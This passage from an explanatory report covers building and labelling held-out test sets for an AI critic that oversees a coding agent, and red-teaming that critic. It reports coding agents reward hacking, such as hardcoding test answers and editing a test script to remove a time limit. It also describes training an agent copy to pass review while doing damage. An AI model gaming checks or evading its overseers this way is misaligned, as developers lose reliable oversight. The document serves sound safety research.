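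Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a lighter rule for when the tester only needs to choose the best version. Under this rule, designed for machine-learning competitions, the tester announces a new score only when it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. This gives developers less to react to, but it still leaks information about the held-out data when there is little of it. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) showed that a determined competitor could overfit severely to a small held-out set using only the best scores. The rule also doesn't remove the luck in the example of 20 versions. If the first version shows 15 misses and the margin is two points, or 6 misses, the lucky version with 8 misses still takes the lead.

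### Each verdict leaks information

A second critic whose scores never enter the reward can still wear out as a test if developers use its verdicts to choose which agents to keep. *Detect Goodhart and shut down* argues for a similar check, because exploiting a flawed objective resembles overfitting, which developers can detect with validation data. But suppose a company discards each agent that the second critic rejects and trains another until one passes. Each verdict gives the company a little information about what passes, and the final agent is one that this critic happens to accept. Over many rounds, this amounts to training on the second critic, though slowly and inefficiently.

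Dwork and colleagues put a limit on this damage. If a check on fresh data would mislead with probability β, then after k bits of earlier feedback it misleads with probability at most 2ᵏ × β. Ten pass-or-fail verdicts carry ten bits, which in the worst case could multiply the risk by 1,024, though an ordinary training run would exploit the verdicts much less efficiently. A written critique can carry thousands of bits, so a held-out critic should return only a pass-or-fail verdict, and only to the people who decide whether to continue. They leak the least information if they respond to a rejection by stopping and looking for the cause in other data. Resetting the agent and drawing again leaks more, especially if the agent keeps a memory of its earlier rejections.

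### Replacing worn cases

If the training loop runs continuously, the company needs a steady supply of new held-out cases. Each new case can start in the final test set, move to the validation set after the decision, and join the training data some months later. Cases should move only in this order. The scarce labels then eventually help improve the critic, so less is lost by holding them out. Reserved repositories have to move whole, because a repository is no longer unfamiliar once the critic has trained on part of it.

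The company cannot replenish a final test set every night, so it has to judge nightly updates on the validation set. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses the related problem of medical software that keeps changing while its data shift. Its approval rules choose among candidate updates at each step to keep total risk over time low, which suits a nightly loop better than judging each update separately.

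The custodian should retire a case early when someone has used it to write a prompt or rule, when a near-copy turns up in the training data, or when the right label has changed because, say, the company now permits an upload that it used to forbid. Removing only the cases that every recent version of the critic gets right makes the set harder, so the critic will seem to have got worse. The company can leave those cases in, or start a new series of scores and run the old and new sets side by side for a while.

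To measure wear, the custodian can seal away part of each new batch. Six months later, the company runs the current critic on the cases it has been using, the sealed cases from the same weeks, and this month's cases. Suppose the critic misses 2.7% of the used cases, 5% of the sealed ones and 8% of the new ones. If the groups are large enough that these differences are unlikely to be chance, wear accounts for 2.3 points of the gap between the used and new cases, and changes in the agent and its tasks account for the other 3. Fresh cases would correct the error due to wear. The other 3 points are a real decline in the critic's performance, and correcting it requires retraining the critic on what the agent does now.

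## Where do reliable labels for the held-out cases come from?

Keeping held-out cases away from the critic and the agent does little good if the labels on them are wrong. Wrong labels distort the score most when the critic is good. Suppose the critic really misses 5% of bad actions and rejects 5% of acceptable ones, but 15 of the 300 held-out actions labelled bad are in fact acceptable. The critic misses about 14 of the 285 bad ones. It also passes about 14 of the 15 mislabelled ones, correctly, and the company counts those as misses too. The measured miss rate comes to 9.5%, nearly double the true one. In general,

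measured miss rate = (1 − e) × m + e × (1 − f)

where e is the share of "bad" labels that are wrong, m is the true miss rate and f is the false-alarm rate.

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 language models as reviewers of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. A module was labeled buggy if it failed its tests in a simulator. In six of the 120 designs, the module labeled buggy did the same thing as the correct one and failed only because of quirks in the simulation. Those six accounted for half of all the bugs the reviewers seemed to miss, and Mahmud removed them from the main results.

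The company with the coding agent can get its labels from four sources:

| Source | What the label records | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inserted flaws** | A defect that someone put there on purpose | Kinds of flaw that nobody thought to insert | Skilled work to make the flaws realistic |
| **Outcomes, such as test results** | Whether the result worked where somebody checked it | Bad conduct that leaves a working result, and requirements that no test covers | Writing good tests, after which each label is cheap |
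| **Better-qualified people** | An expert's opinion of the action | Flaws the expert overlooks, and facts missing from the record | Up to an hour or so per case |
| **Problems confirmed after deployment** | A fault that someone found and accepted as real | Everything that nobody has found yet | Months of waiting |

### Inserted flaws

Only about one in a hundred of the agent's actions is bad, so finding 300 bad ones by labelling randomly chosen actions would mean labelling about 30,000. At five minutes each, that would take about 2,500 hours. It is much quicker to take an action that looks acceptable and damage it, for example by replacing a correct repair with an edit that disables the failing test.

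OpenAI used this method in 2024 to train and test CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that wrote critiques of code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into Python code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. The researchers also gave them access to a critic and asked them to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, but did not strictly enforce this. Contractors then compared four critiques of the same code without knowing who or what had written them.

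The written description of the bug made the comparison more reliable. Raters agreed more often on whether a critique had named the known bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained trivial complaints. A critic trained only on unmodified code did much worse in automated tests, and the researchers suspect inconsistent ratings were the reason.

On code with inserted bugs, raters preferred the model's critiques to those of human contractors more than 80% of the time. On natural errors, which ChatGPT had made and an earlier rater had caught, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques in 63% of cases. The paper gives a 69% confidence interval for that figure; a 95% interval would run from about 58% to 67%. The human reviewers had a median of five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. These preference rates don't measure how often bugs were detected, because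 raters also considered length, style and usefulness.

In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk given after he left OpenAI, Jan Leike (2024), who had managed the team, pointed out that the bug-finding test used the same kind of inserted flaws as the training, so the critic was bound to do well on it. He said the results were inconclusive on the more important test, which was whether critiques make people's judgements more accurate. In that experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one of two solutions to a hard programming problem, without running the code. They did slightly better with critiques, but the difference could have been noise. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the test was unfair to the critic, because they had sampled many solutions to find pairs hard enough to challenge people, while the critic had only one attempt at each.

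Before the researchers added a search over many possible critiques, training on inserted bugs had also taught CriticGPT to leave out many types of error that were rare among those bugs. A test made only of inserted bugs would hardly have detected these omissions.

Inserted flaws can be harder or easier to find than natural ones. In the CriticGPT experiment, they were harder for people to find and more severe, partly because a person had already caught every natural error in the comparison. Mahmud found that inserted bugs were easier to catch in 42 chip designs that had both kinds. The 12 reviewers missed 28 of 504 natural bugs, which other language models had made while writing the code, and only 9 of 504 inserted ones. The inserted bugs were mechanical changes to a single operator, such as a flipped comparison, whereas the natural bugs were in code that a model had written to look right.

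AI code reviewers can score much lower on real bugs than on inserted ones. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), their F1 score fell from 0.847 to 0.066 when the test contained only real samples. The inserted bugs were typically about five lines long and followed well-known patterns. However, F1 also falls when a reviewer flags a real problem that nobody has labelled, so the drop may exaggerate how many real bugs the reviewers missed.

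More careful insertion makes inserted bugs more like natural ones. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) asked programmers with more than five years of Python experience to tell inserted bugs from natural ones in a mixed set, and found no evidence that they could do so reliably. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) trained a model to reverse real bug fixes, and the resulting bugs reflected real development better than bugs that a language model wrote on request. Neither result guarantees the right mix of flaws, because whole types of bug could be missing even if every inserted bug looks natural.

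The company should therefore report its miss rates on inserted and natural flaws separately. If the critic misses 3% of 200 inserted flaws and 10% of 100 natural ones, the combined miss rate is 5.3%. If next month's set has 250 inserted flaws and 50 natural ones, the combined rate drops to 4.2% even though the critic hasn't improved.

Inserting a flaw makes a case worse than the original, as Leike notes, but the original may already have been bad. The 700 acceptable cases in each held-out set therefore need labels from another source. The company should also count a catch only when the critic names the inserted flaw, because a critic that rejects almost everything will reject most flawed cases whether or not it finds the flaw. In Mahmud's test, Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the buggy modules but gave the right reason for only 41%.

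### Tests and other outcomes

The company can run the agent's code to see whether it works, rather than ask for anyone's opinion. The usual safeguard against cheating is to keep some tests secret, so that an agent that has only memorised the answers to the visible tests will fail the others.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) measured how well this works. The researchers gave three coding agents (OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI) 154 hard problems from programming contests. Each agent worked in a folder where it could read and edit the tests. The researchers held back 30% of the tests for each problem, up to ten, without telling the agents.

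Fourteen of the submitted programs passed the visible tests and failed at least one secret test. Seven were reward hacks, such as programs with the expected answers written into the code. Three relied on shortcuts that gave the right output in many cases without solving the problem. The other four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or overlooked an unusual input, so 4 of the 14 failures were false alarms.

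The secret tests also missed some bad behaviour. Three of Claude Code's shortcut programs passed every test. Other programs that hacked or took shortcuts failed even the visible tests, so examining only successful programs would have missed them. In one run, Gemini edited the test script to remove its time limit, but its final program was correct. The test result correctly labels that program but not the edit, which a critic that reviews an agent's actions has to judge.

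Gabor and colleagues got better results from language models that read the problem and the finished program. On problems with clear instructions, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one legitimate program and missed no known hack. However, the data contained only 12 positive examples, and apart from spot checks, people reviewed only the 27 cases that at least one method had flagged. A hack that no method flagged would probably have gone unnoticed. Contest programs are also short and self-contained, so they are likely easier to judge than work in a large repository.

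Tests written for one purpose can give misleading labels when a company uses them for another. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that the tests in a project's pull requests (proposed changes to its code) may be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change. A different solution that works equally well can then fail the tests, and if the critic correctly approves it, the company wrongly records a miss.

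Using production outcomes as labels avoids artificial tests, but the outcomes are harder to interpret. Labels from real use are scarce, and Wang and colleagues explain that they can also be wrong. Several conversations with an agent may contribute to one pull request. If it is merged, they all get the same "success" label, even if later work overwrote some of the earlier work. Users' ratings may reflect first impressions or accidental clicks, and a user may find a bug only after rating the work.

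Code survival, the share of the agent's lines that remain in the final change, assigns credit more precisely than merging does. OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026), the developers' own summary, presents survival as the better training signal because critics trained on it reached an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.58 for critics trained on merging. These scores are hard to compare because the researchers tested each critic against its own kind of label. The gap also nearly disappeared, with AUCs of 0.65 for survival and 0.64 for merging, when they trained critics on the outcomes alone, without labels for the agent's behaviour.

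A more basic limitation for a safety reviewer is that survival labels exist only for work that ends up in a saved code change. If the agent posts a private file to a public website, no line of code records the action, so it gets no label.

### Better-qualified people

Tests can also be too lenient, and expert review can reveal this. In SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming problems, an agent succeeds if its code passes the project's tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers of such projects to review agents' code that had passed. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of it, even after an adjustment for inconsistency in their own decisions. The study covered four maintainers, three projects and 296 contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of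 AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. Unlike human contributors, the agents could not revise their work after comments, and code that a maintainer rejects is not necessarily unsafe.

One established way to test oversight methods, called sandwiching, is to pay someone who knows more than the usual labellers for better labels. This is expensive. If each case took as long as a critique in the CriticGPT experiment, labelling 1,000 held-out actions would take about 830 hours, or nearly 1,700 if each were labelled twice. Many of the agent's actions are simple and would take far less time, so the company could send only the difficult ones to its best engineers. Leike warns that the method will eventually fail because, on hard enough tasks, there will be nobody better to hire.

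Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) observe in *CR-Bench-v2* that even qualified code reviewers disagree, especially about design and ease of maintenance. Qualified people also miss flaws. OpenAI ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that one contractor had rated flawless. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, contractors read its critique, and in 24% of these cases they decided that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. When second contractors rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The two figures are not directly comparable, because CriticGPT selected the answers in the first group and its critiques may have led some contractors to accept false complaints. They still suggest that a single expert's "acceptable" rating is a weak label.

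The standard remedy is to have two people label each case independently. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) describes doing this for 1,987 reviewers' comments on instruction files for coding agents. Two people read each comment, inspected the project, searched the web, and marked the comment "keep", "drop" or "unsure". After settling their disagreements, they removed 25 comments (about 1.3%) as mistaken.

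Agreement is sometimes much worse. In *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent and a person independently checked 100 entries in a list of software bugs. The agent rejected 17 and the person rejected 12, but only six entries were rejected by both. Their kappa was 0.29, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers decided this evidence was too weak to justify deleting any entries. That was reasonable for comparing bug finders that all score far below 100%, but if a tenth of the company's "bad" labels were wrong, those errors could obscure a true miss rate of 5%.

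Turning an expert's judgement into a test makes it easier to check. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) turned human review comments from 184 pull requests into 234 tests. Each test had to fail on the original code and pass after a repair, and a coding agent had to be able to make the repair from the human comment. The resulting labels reflect what an expert thought mattered, and anyone can reproduce them. This method works only for complaints about behaviour that a program can test, which excludes most questions of permission.

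### Problems confirmed after deployment

Natural flaws found in real use make good labels if the person responsible for the code agrees that they are real. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues took problems that an earlier version of the company's automated code reviewer had flagged and people had verified, then measured how many a newer version found with different amounts of computation. Beyond a small budget, extra computation mainly improved the reviewer's calibration and reduced its false alarms. When the researchers cut the budget, recall fell more steeply on model-written code than on human-written code. Recall measured on human-written code may therefore overestimate a critic's recall on an agent's work, particularly if the critic has to be fast.

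The study cannot measure how many new problems the reviewer finds. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that if the reviewer raises a new concern when it has more time, the set of known problems cannot show whether the concern is valid, so a person has to check. The set also came from comments by an earlier version of the same reviewer. If both versions miss some type of bug, that type will rarely appear in the set, and the measured recall will be too high.

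OpenAI also tracked how programmers responded to its reviewer's comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely on its own, and 46% of those comments led to a code change, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. OpenAI took the similar rates as a sign that the reviewer remained effective on model-written code, but noted that it had no clean, direct measurement. Programmers may ignore a valid comment or act on a mistaken one, and they may look less carefully at code they didn't write. More importantly, response rates cover only the comments the reviewer made, so they don't measure how many problems it missed.

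The PROBE study shows how incomplete a set of confirmed problems can be. Paina and colleagues collected 2,457 bugs that were present in 20 open-source projects at the start of 2025 and that maintainers fixed during the next 18 months. They asked ten AI models to search the projects for bugs. The best run found 20.8% of the known bugs, and no more than 8.1% of any model's reports matched one. Yet a panel of AI judges, which examined a sample of the reports and tried to demonstrate each bug by running the code, confirmed 84% of the unmatched reports as real. A person who graded 180 reports without seeing the panel's verdicts agreed with it on 93% of those where both reached a conclusion.

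Most of these real bugs were missing from the list because maintainers had not fixed them. Paina and colleagues estimate from the rate of repairs that maintainers will fix between 5,200 and 9,400 of the original bugs within five to ten years. The 2,457 fixed in the first 18 months are 26–47% of that total. A bug finder that reported exactly the bugs maintainers would eventually fix would therefore have appeared wrong more than half the time after 18 months.

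Confirmed problems can therefore help estimate the critic's miss rate but not its false-alarm rate. For this reason, *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026), a study of code review with access to the agent's working record, reports how many known defects its reviewers found and does not count their other comments as errors. To estimate false alarms, the company has to check a random sample of the critic's rejections by hand. The miss rate on confirmed problems also applies only to the kinds of problems that people eventually notice, and an agent that quietly weakens a test may cause no visible trouble for years.

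### When the labeller and the critic make the same mistake

Labels that are wrong because of a simulator's quirks make a critic look worse than it is, while labels from someone who shares the critic's blind spots make it look better. Suppose the held-out data really contain 320 bad actions and the critic passes 35 of them, a miss rate of 11%. If the labeller also mistakes 20 of those 35 for acceptable actions, the company will record 300 bad actions and 15 misses, and report a miss rate of 5%.

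Companies are likely to have this problem if they use a second language model as the labeller to save money. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model grading other models systematically overrates those less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer correct whenever it would have given the same answer.

A second model from another developer is not a fully independent check, because models from different developers tend to make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models to choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91–93% of the time on one dataset. But they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as expected if their errors were independent, and the average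 correlation between their errors was 0.56.

The effect on a panel of n judges follows from a standard approximation:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. For the three leading models, this is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. Ten judges built from smaller open models had a lower correlation, 0.21, and were worth about 3.5 independent ones. The formula describes how precisely a panel estimates an average, so it doesn't directly give the accuracy of a majority vote, but it does show why unanimous agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

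Adding more graders of the same sort soon stops helping. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were equivalent to between 2.0 and 2.4 independent ones, and the best single judge did better than the whole panel. Switching to another type of model may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by a different kind of scoring model. Hossain and colleagues got more independent evidence by mixing leading models with small open ones, but on one dataset the mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models alone.

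A better remedy is to vary the evidence as well as the grader. The company could label some actions by having a person read the record, others by running the code, and others by asking the users involved. People should label each action before they see the critic's verdict. If they need an AI's critique to find subtle flaws, it should come from a model other than the critic, and they should note which labels depended on it.

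Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure how accurate the judges are and which errors they share. This works for common errors, but a blind spot that affects 1% of cases has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 trusted examples. The company should therefore choose some of the trusted examples from the types of action it worries about most.

The company needs to recheck a random sample of the actions that both the labeller and the critic considered acceptable, as well as the cases where they disagree. Mahmud's audit shows that rechecking disagreements can be worthwhile, and one of the remaining chip designs, which all 12 reviewers got wrong, turned out to have a specification that contradicted its reference solution. But if the company rechecks only the apparent misses, every correction will lower the measured miss rate, because the recheck will not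 cover the unacceptable actions that both the labeller and the critic accepted.

### When the record does not settle the label

Careful review doesn't settle every dispute about labels. For example, whether an agent may overwrite a project's history after a request to "clean up the PR" depends on what the user meant. If two engineers both answer "yes", they are both guessing at the user's intent, so their agreement doesn't show that the label is correct.

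Nine of Gabor and colleagues' problems had tests that contradicted the instructions or accepted only one of several correct answers. On these, Codex cheated by writing expected answers into its code 44% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the clear problems. But the label "cheating" is debatable here, because an agent that changes a faulty test to accept every correct answer has tampered with the test and may also have done what a sensible user would want.

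The agent's own intent can be just as unclear. Suppose it passes text from a web form straight to a database, which lets an attacker insert commands. The saved actions look the same whether this was a mistake or sabotage. Labellers should therefore judge what the action did and whether anyone had authorised it, because nobody can verify a label about whether the agent was malicious.

The company can settle some of these cases by gathering more information, for example by asking the user what a request meant while the user still remembers. Trębacz and colleagues note that checks during training can use extra information about the task instead of relying on guesses about the programmer's intentions, whereas a reviewer in ordinary use often has to guess. If labellers use information that the critic does not get, the label may be correct even though the critic could not have worked it out. The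 company should mark these cases and give the critic more context or have it ask the user, because a better-trained critic would still miss them.

For the rest, labellers need a third option, "undecidable". Many cases may fall into it. In the PROBE study, 49 of the 180 bug reports that a person graded were inconclusive for the person, the AI panel or both. Forcing a verdict on such cases would add noisy labels that look like reliable ones.

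The company can still report a range for the critic's miss rate. Suppose labellers agree that 280 actions are bad, and the critic misses 14 of them. The labellers can't decide on another 20, of which the critic passes ten and rejects ten. If only the ten it rejected are really bad, its miss rate is 14 out of 290, or 4.8%. If only the ten it passed are bad, its miss rate is 24 out of 290, or 8.3%. If the company would make the same decision at both ends of the range, it doesn't need to resolve the 20 cases. Otherwise it has to clarify its rules about what the agent may do and relabel the cases.

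Labellers in a hurry may also use the third option for anything difficult, which removes the hardest cases from the score. The company should therefore publish how many cases get this label and have a second person check a sample of them. If the critic may abstain as well, its abstentions have to count against it in some way. Mahmud allowed reviewers to abstain but treated every abstention as a wrong answer when calculating accuracy.

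The company also shouldn't drop undecidable actions from the nightly reward. Cursor's model learned to issue broken commands when its developers discarded the examples that contained them. Similarly, an agent that never loses reward for an ambiguous action could learn to make its bad actions ambiguous.

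## How does red-teaming make a validation set harder than training?

A held-out set with correct labels can still miss the critic's worst mistakes. The bad actions in a random sample of the agent's work are mostly ones the agent already takes often, but training may make a very rare one common. The usual remedy is *red-teaming*, in which people or models search for cases on which a system fails. Adding cases that the critic gets wrong, or is likely to get wrong, turns a held-out set into a *strengthened set*.

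The argument for making this search stronger than training goes like this:

1. Training on the critic's verdicts works as a search for outputs that the critic overrates.
2. A weaker search during testing can miss overrated outputs that training will find.
3. The test search should therefore be the stronger of the two. Otherwise, a test that finds nothing is weak evidence that training will find nothing.

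### Does training search for the critic's mistakes?

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) states a strong version of the first premise, treating a policy in training as an adversary that will inevitably find and exploit inaccuracies in a learned reward model. This would be true if the policy maximised its reward perfectly and the reward model overrated the highest-scoring outputs. But real training stops well short of the maximum, and it also rewards good work. In the *Calibrated Decision Rewards* experiment, the judge still did not overrate the model on average after 100 training steps.

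The training formula given earlier shows when a rare fault will spread. Training that fully optimises the formula multiplies each output's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the reward, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Take a fault that the critic always passes and that the agent commits in 1 of 10,000 attempts, and set β to 0.1. On a task where every other attempt gets a 0, the fault's share of attempts rises to

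0.0001 × e¹⁰ / (0.0001 × e¹⁰ + 0.9999) ≈ 69%

On a task where half of the other attempts get a 1, the share only doubles, from 0.01% to 0.02%, because acceptable work earns the same reward and is far more common. So training pushes the agent hardest to exploit the critic's mistakes on tasks it can't do properly. Cursor's model learned to issue broken commands on tasks like these.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that an AI system is more likely to exploit a helper model, such as a critic, when the helper supplies its training signal. The likelihood also depends on the computing power available to develop an exploit. Other safety researchers reply that a fragile reward model is tolerable if developers keep retraining it on judgements of the policy's latest outputs, because an exploit then earns reward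 only briefly. They think developers should test the whole oversight process, including the people and tools behind those judgements.

The reply holds only if somebody can still judge the outputs correctly. If experts relabel some of the coding agent's actions every week and the company retrains the critic on the new labels, an exploit that the experts recognise may last only a week or two. But in the invented company's nightly loop, nobody corrects the critic, so it is the only oversight.

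### What does a random sample miss?

The second premise is a matter of arithmetic. If a fault turns up with probability p in each sample, the chance that n independent samples contain it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault turns up once in 10,000 samples, a random set of 1,000 has a 9.5% chance of containing it. The company would need about 30,000 samples to have a 95% chance. A million training samples would contain the fault about 100 times, even if training didn't make it more common.

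The invented company scores 2,000 actions a day, so it needs about 500 days to score a million. But it scores 60,000 in a month, and on average six of those will contain the fault and get a 1 from the critic.

A critic may also have many rare blind spots. If it had 100, each turning up once in 10,000 samples, then 1,000 random samples would probably reveal nine or ten of them. Nearly all of them would come up in training within a few weeks.

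A directed search improves these figures by making the fault more common among its samples:

| Search | How often the fault turns up | Chance of finding it in 1,000 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Random sampling** | 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | About 30,000 |
| **Directed, ten times as likely to produce it** | 1 in 1,000 | 63% | About 3,000 |
| **Directed, 50 times as likely** | 1 in 200 | 99.3% | About 600 |
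| **Directed at the wrong kind of fault** | 1 in 100,000 | 1% | About 300,000 |

Training a model to search also uses samples. If the red team needs 20,000 attempts to become 50 times as likely to produce the fault, it saves only about a third of the 30,000 samples that random sampling would need. The saving is much larger for rarer faults, or when the same training helps the red team find many faults.

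### Compute is only a rough measure of search strength

The third step compares the strength of two searches. Judging this by how much computation they use can be badly misleading, as Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) show in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*. They trained a language model to write answers that one reward model scored above a threshold and a second scored low. They used a third, larger reward model in place of human judgement to decide whether each answer was really worse than the one it was paired with.

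On test prompts, this directed search succeeded 100% of the time. For comparison, the researchers continued ordinary training on the target's reward for three times as many steps as gave the best policy. Answers from that overtrained policy succeeded 7.6% of the time. Under a stricter rule, which required the third model to score the answer far below normal, the rates were 100% and 1.3%. Two older attack methods never met the stricter rule, even though they made 50 attempts per prompt and the directed search made four.

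Model size was an equally poor guide. The searching model, with 8 billion parameters, succeeded more than 80% of the time against leading reward models, one of which had 340 billion.

These results are encouraging for testers. Ordinary training finds the critic's mistakes only as a by-product of optimizing for reward, so a search that targets them directly can outperform it without a huge amount of computation. But a developer can't assume that a search is stronger than training just because it used more computation.

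More computation also can't make up for a poor trusted check, because the red team earns reward only for faults that the check recognises. If the critic and the check share a blind spot, the search will never reveal it, but it can still be exploited in training, which requires only the critic's approval.

### Testing whether oversight is adequate

Some AI safety researchers have proposed using this kind of search to measure oversight directly. They call an oversight process *locally adequate* for a model and setting if it can tell when that model's actions in that setting would do harm, at least when the model knows they would. To test this, a red team trains a copy of the model to take actions that the process rates highly but the testers know are bad. If the red team tries hard and fails, the process is probably adequate for that model in that setting. The testers repeat the test whenever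 the model or setting changes, so they don't have to extrapolate from weaker models or other kinds of work.

The testers need some way of knowing that an action is bad when the overseer doesn't. The proposal offers several:

- They can spend more on each check than anyone could afford during training. An expert might take an hour over an action that the critic judged in seconds.
- They can change the task so that success leaves a visible trace. For example, they can challenge the red team to write code that passes review and then deletes a particular file on a server it may not touch. Gaining access to the server is the hard part, and it would be just as hard in an attack with invisible effects.
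- They can withhold information from the overseer. It might judge political forecasts using only what people knew two years ago, while the testers know what happened next.
- They can train two copies to win approval while contradicting each other. At least one must then be wrong, and the testers don't need to know which. Failing to produce a contradiction proves less, because the overseer may push both copies towards the same wrong answer.

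When a trusted verdict is available for every action, the red team's reward can be a simple combination:

reward = α × critic's verdict − (1 − α) × trusted verdict

When α is 0.5 and verdicts are 1 or 0, a bad action that the critic passes scores 0.5. An acceptable action that passes and a bad action that the critic catches both score 0, and an acceptable action that it wrongly rejects scores −0.5. When α is 0.9, a bad action that passes scores 0.9 and an acceptable one that passes scores 0.8, so the copy gains little by misbehaving. When α is 1, red-teaming is the same as ordinary training.

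The red team trains a copy of the coding agent at each of several values of α and compares the copies' scores. Suppose the critic gives ordinary versions of the agent an average score of 0.93 to 0.95. One copy averages 0.94, but the trusted check shows that 12% of its actions are bad, compared with 1% for the real agent. The company then knows that an agent scoring 0.94 could take bad actions twelve times as often as the current one.

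Sandwiching, by contrast, uses better-informed labellers to judge the outcome of one normal training run. The next run may exploit a weakness that this one happened to miss. However, sandwiching can detect improvements in the model's own tendencies, which a test of the overseer alone does not measure, so the proposal recommends using both kinds of test.

### The Codenames experiment

One group of researchers tried this on a simplified version of the party game Codenames. They trained a small language model, Llama 2 7B, to give a one-word clue. A fixed program then guessed words in order of their similarity to the clue until it hit one of four bad words. The true score was the number of good words it guessed before that.

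The researchers wrote simulated overseers to estimate this score and supply the reward. They designed one to ignore two of the four bad words. In some runs, they also gave the model a bonus for exploiting this flaw. The bonus depended on how far the flawed overseer's reward exceeded a flawless overseer's, and was zero when the two agreed.

With the flawed overseer and no bonus, the model's true score was 2.78, though the overseer estimated 4.22. Adding the bonus lowered the true score to 1.73, while the overseer's estimate fell only to 4.00. With a flawless overseer, the true score was 3.29.

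The researchers then trained a second model to object to the clues, so that the flawed overseer only had to decide whether an objection was valid. With these objections, the bonus lowered the true score only from 2.95 to 2.87. The two forms of oversight had looked almost equally good without the bonus, with true scores of 2.78 for the overseer alone and 2.95 with the second model, but the search revealed that the overseer alone was much easier to exploit.

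Each figure comes from a single training run, and the two arrangements used different reward scales, so the comparison is rough. The flaws were also simpler than those of a real critic. The experiment gave another reason not to measure a search by how much computation it uses. A simple program that sampled many clues and kept the one with the highest reward exploited the flaws more than the language model did at a similar level of optimisation, though the researchers were not sure why.

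### Building the strengthened set

The company with the coding agent could apply the method to its critic as follows:

1. **Copy the agent and freeze the critic.** A search that starts from the real agent is more likely to find faults that the real agent could learn. The copy has to run in a sealed test environment, because the company is training it to do damage without being caught.
2. **Reward actions that the critic passes and a trusted check rejects.** At five minutes each, people would need 10,000 hours to check 120,000 attempts, so the check has to be automatic during the search. It could run the code, look for a visible trace, or use a slower critic with more information.
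3. **Give the copy more attempts than the agent will have before the next test.** If the company tests the critic monthly, the agent will train on about 60,000 scored actions between tests. The red team might get 120,000 attempts, divided among several starting points.
4. **Have people verify the finds without seeing the critic's verdict.**
5. **Group the near-copies.** Reinforcement learning repeats whatever works, so 200 verified finds might contain only 30 distinct kinds of fault.
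6. **Divide the finds by kind.** The company could put 20 kinds into the critic's training data and keep the other ten away from all training of the critic and the agent.

Bukharin and colleagues used their second reward model as the check in step 2. In ordinary answers, the correlation between the two reward models' disagreement and answer quality was only −0.05. In answers from the directed search, it was −0.70, so strong disagreement usually meant a bad answer. Disagreement is therefore useful for guiding a search, but not for labelling the agent's everyday work.

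They also skipped the human verification in step 4 and added the examples they found directly to the reward model's training data. This was a reasonable way to save effort given how often the attack succeeded, but in a test set, every acceptable action among those examples would wrongly count as a miss.

The division in step 6 serves the same purpose as the earlier split by type of flaw. If the retrained critic approves 5% of fresh flawed cases from the 20 kinds it has seen and 60% of those from the other ten, it has learned to catch those 20 kinds and little else. In its alignment research, Anthropic similarly uses three to five benchmarks for each type of alignment failure as the score to improve and holds other benchmarks out.

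### When the policy and the reward model fail together

Searching for faults in the critic alone doesn't show whether the agent would ever produce the outputs that the critic misjudges. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested a small language model and its reward model together. Another model wrote requests for harmful content, each with a harmful answer and a safe one, and a separate AI judge assessed the small model's own replies.

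In some cases, the reward model gave a harmful answer a high score, but the policy didn't produce anything like it. In others, the policy produced a harmful answer and the reward model scored it low, so training could correct the policy. In the worst cases, the policy produced a harmful answer and the reward model scored it highly. For a critic in an online loop, faults that the policy doesn't yet commit still belong in the strengthened set, because training would reward them as soon as they appeared.

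The search built its requests from a structured list of components. It first sampled components uniformly, then favored those that had exposed failures and others in the same category. When Liang and colleagues retrained both models using the failures it found, the policy gave completely safe answers to 97% and 95% of the prompts in two safety benchmarks. The figures were 91% and 88% when they used failures found by uniform sampling alone.

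The first search took nine hours on eight graphics processors and found failures at a rate of 63.5%. After the researchers retrained the reward model and then the policy, a second search found failures at a rate of 4.3%. They describe most of the remaining failures as ambiguous cases, where further training would make the policy refuse too many harmless requests.

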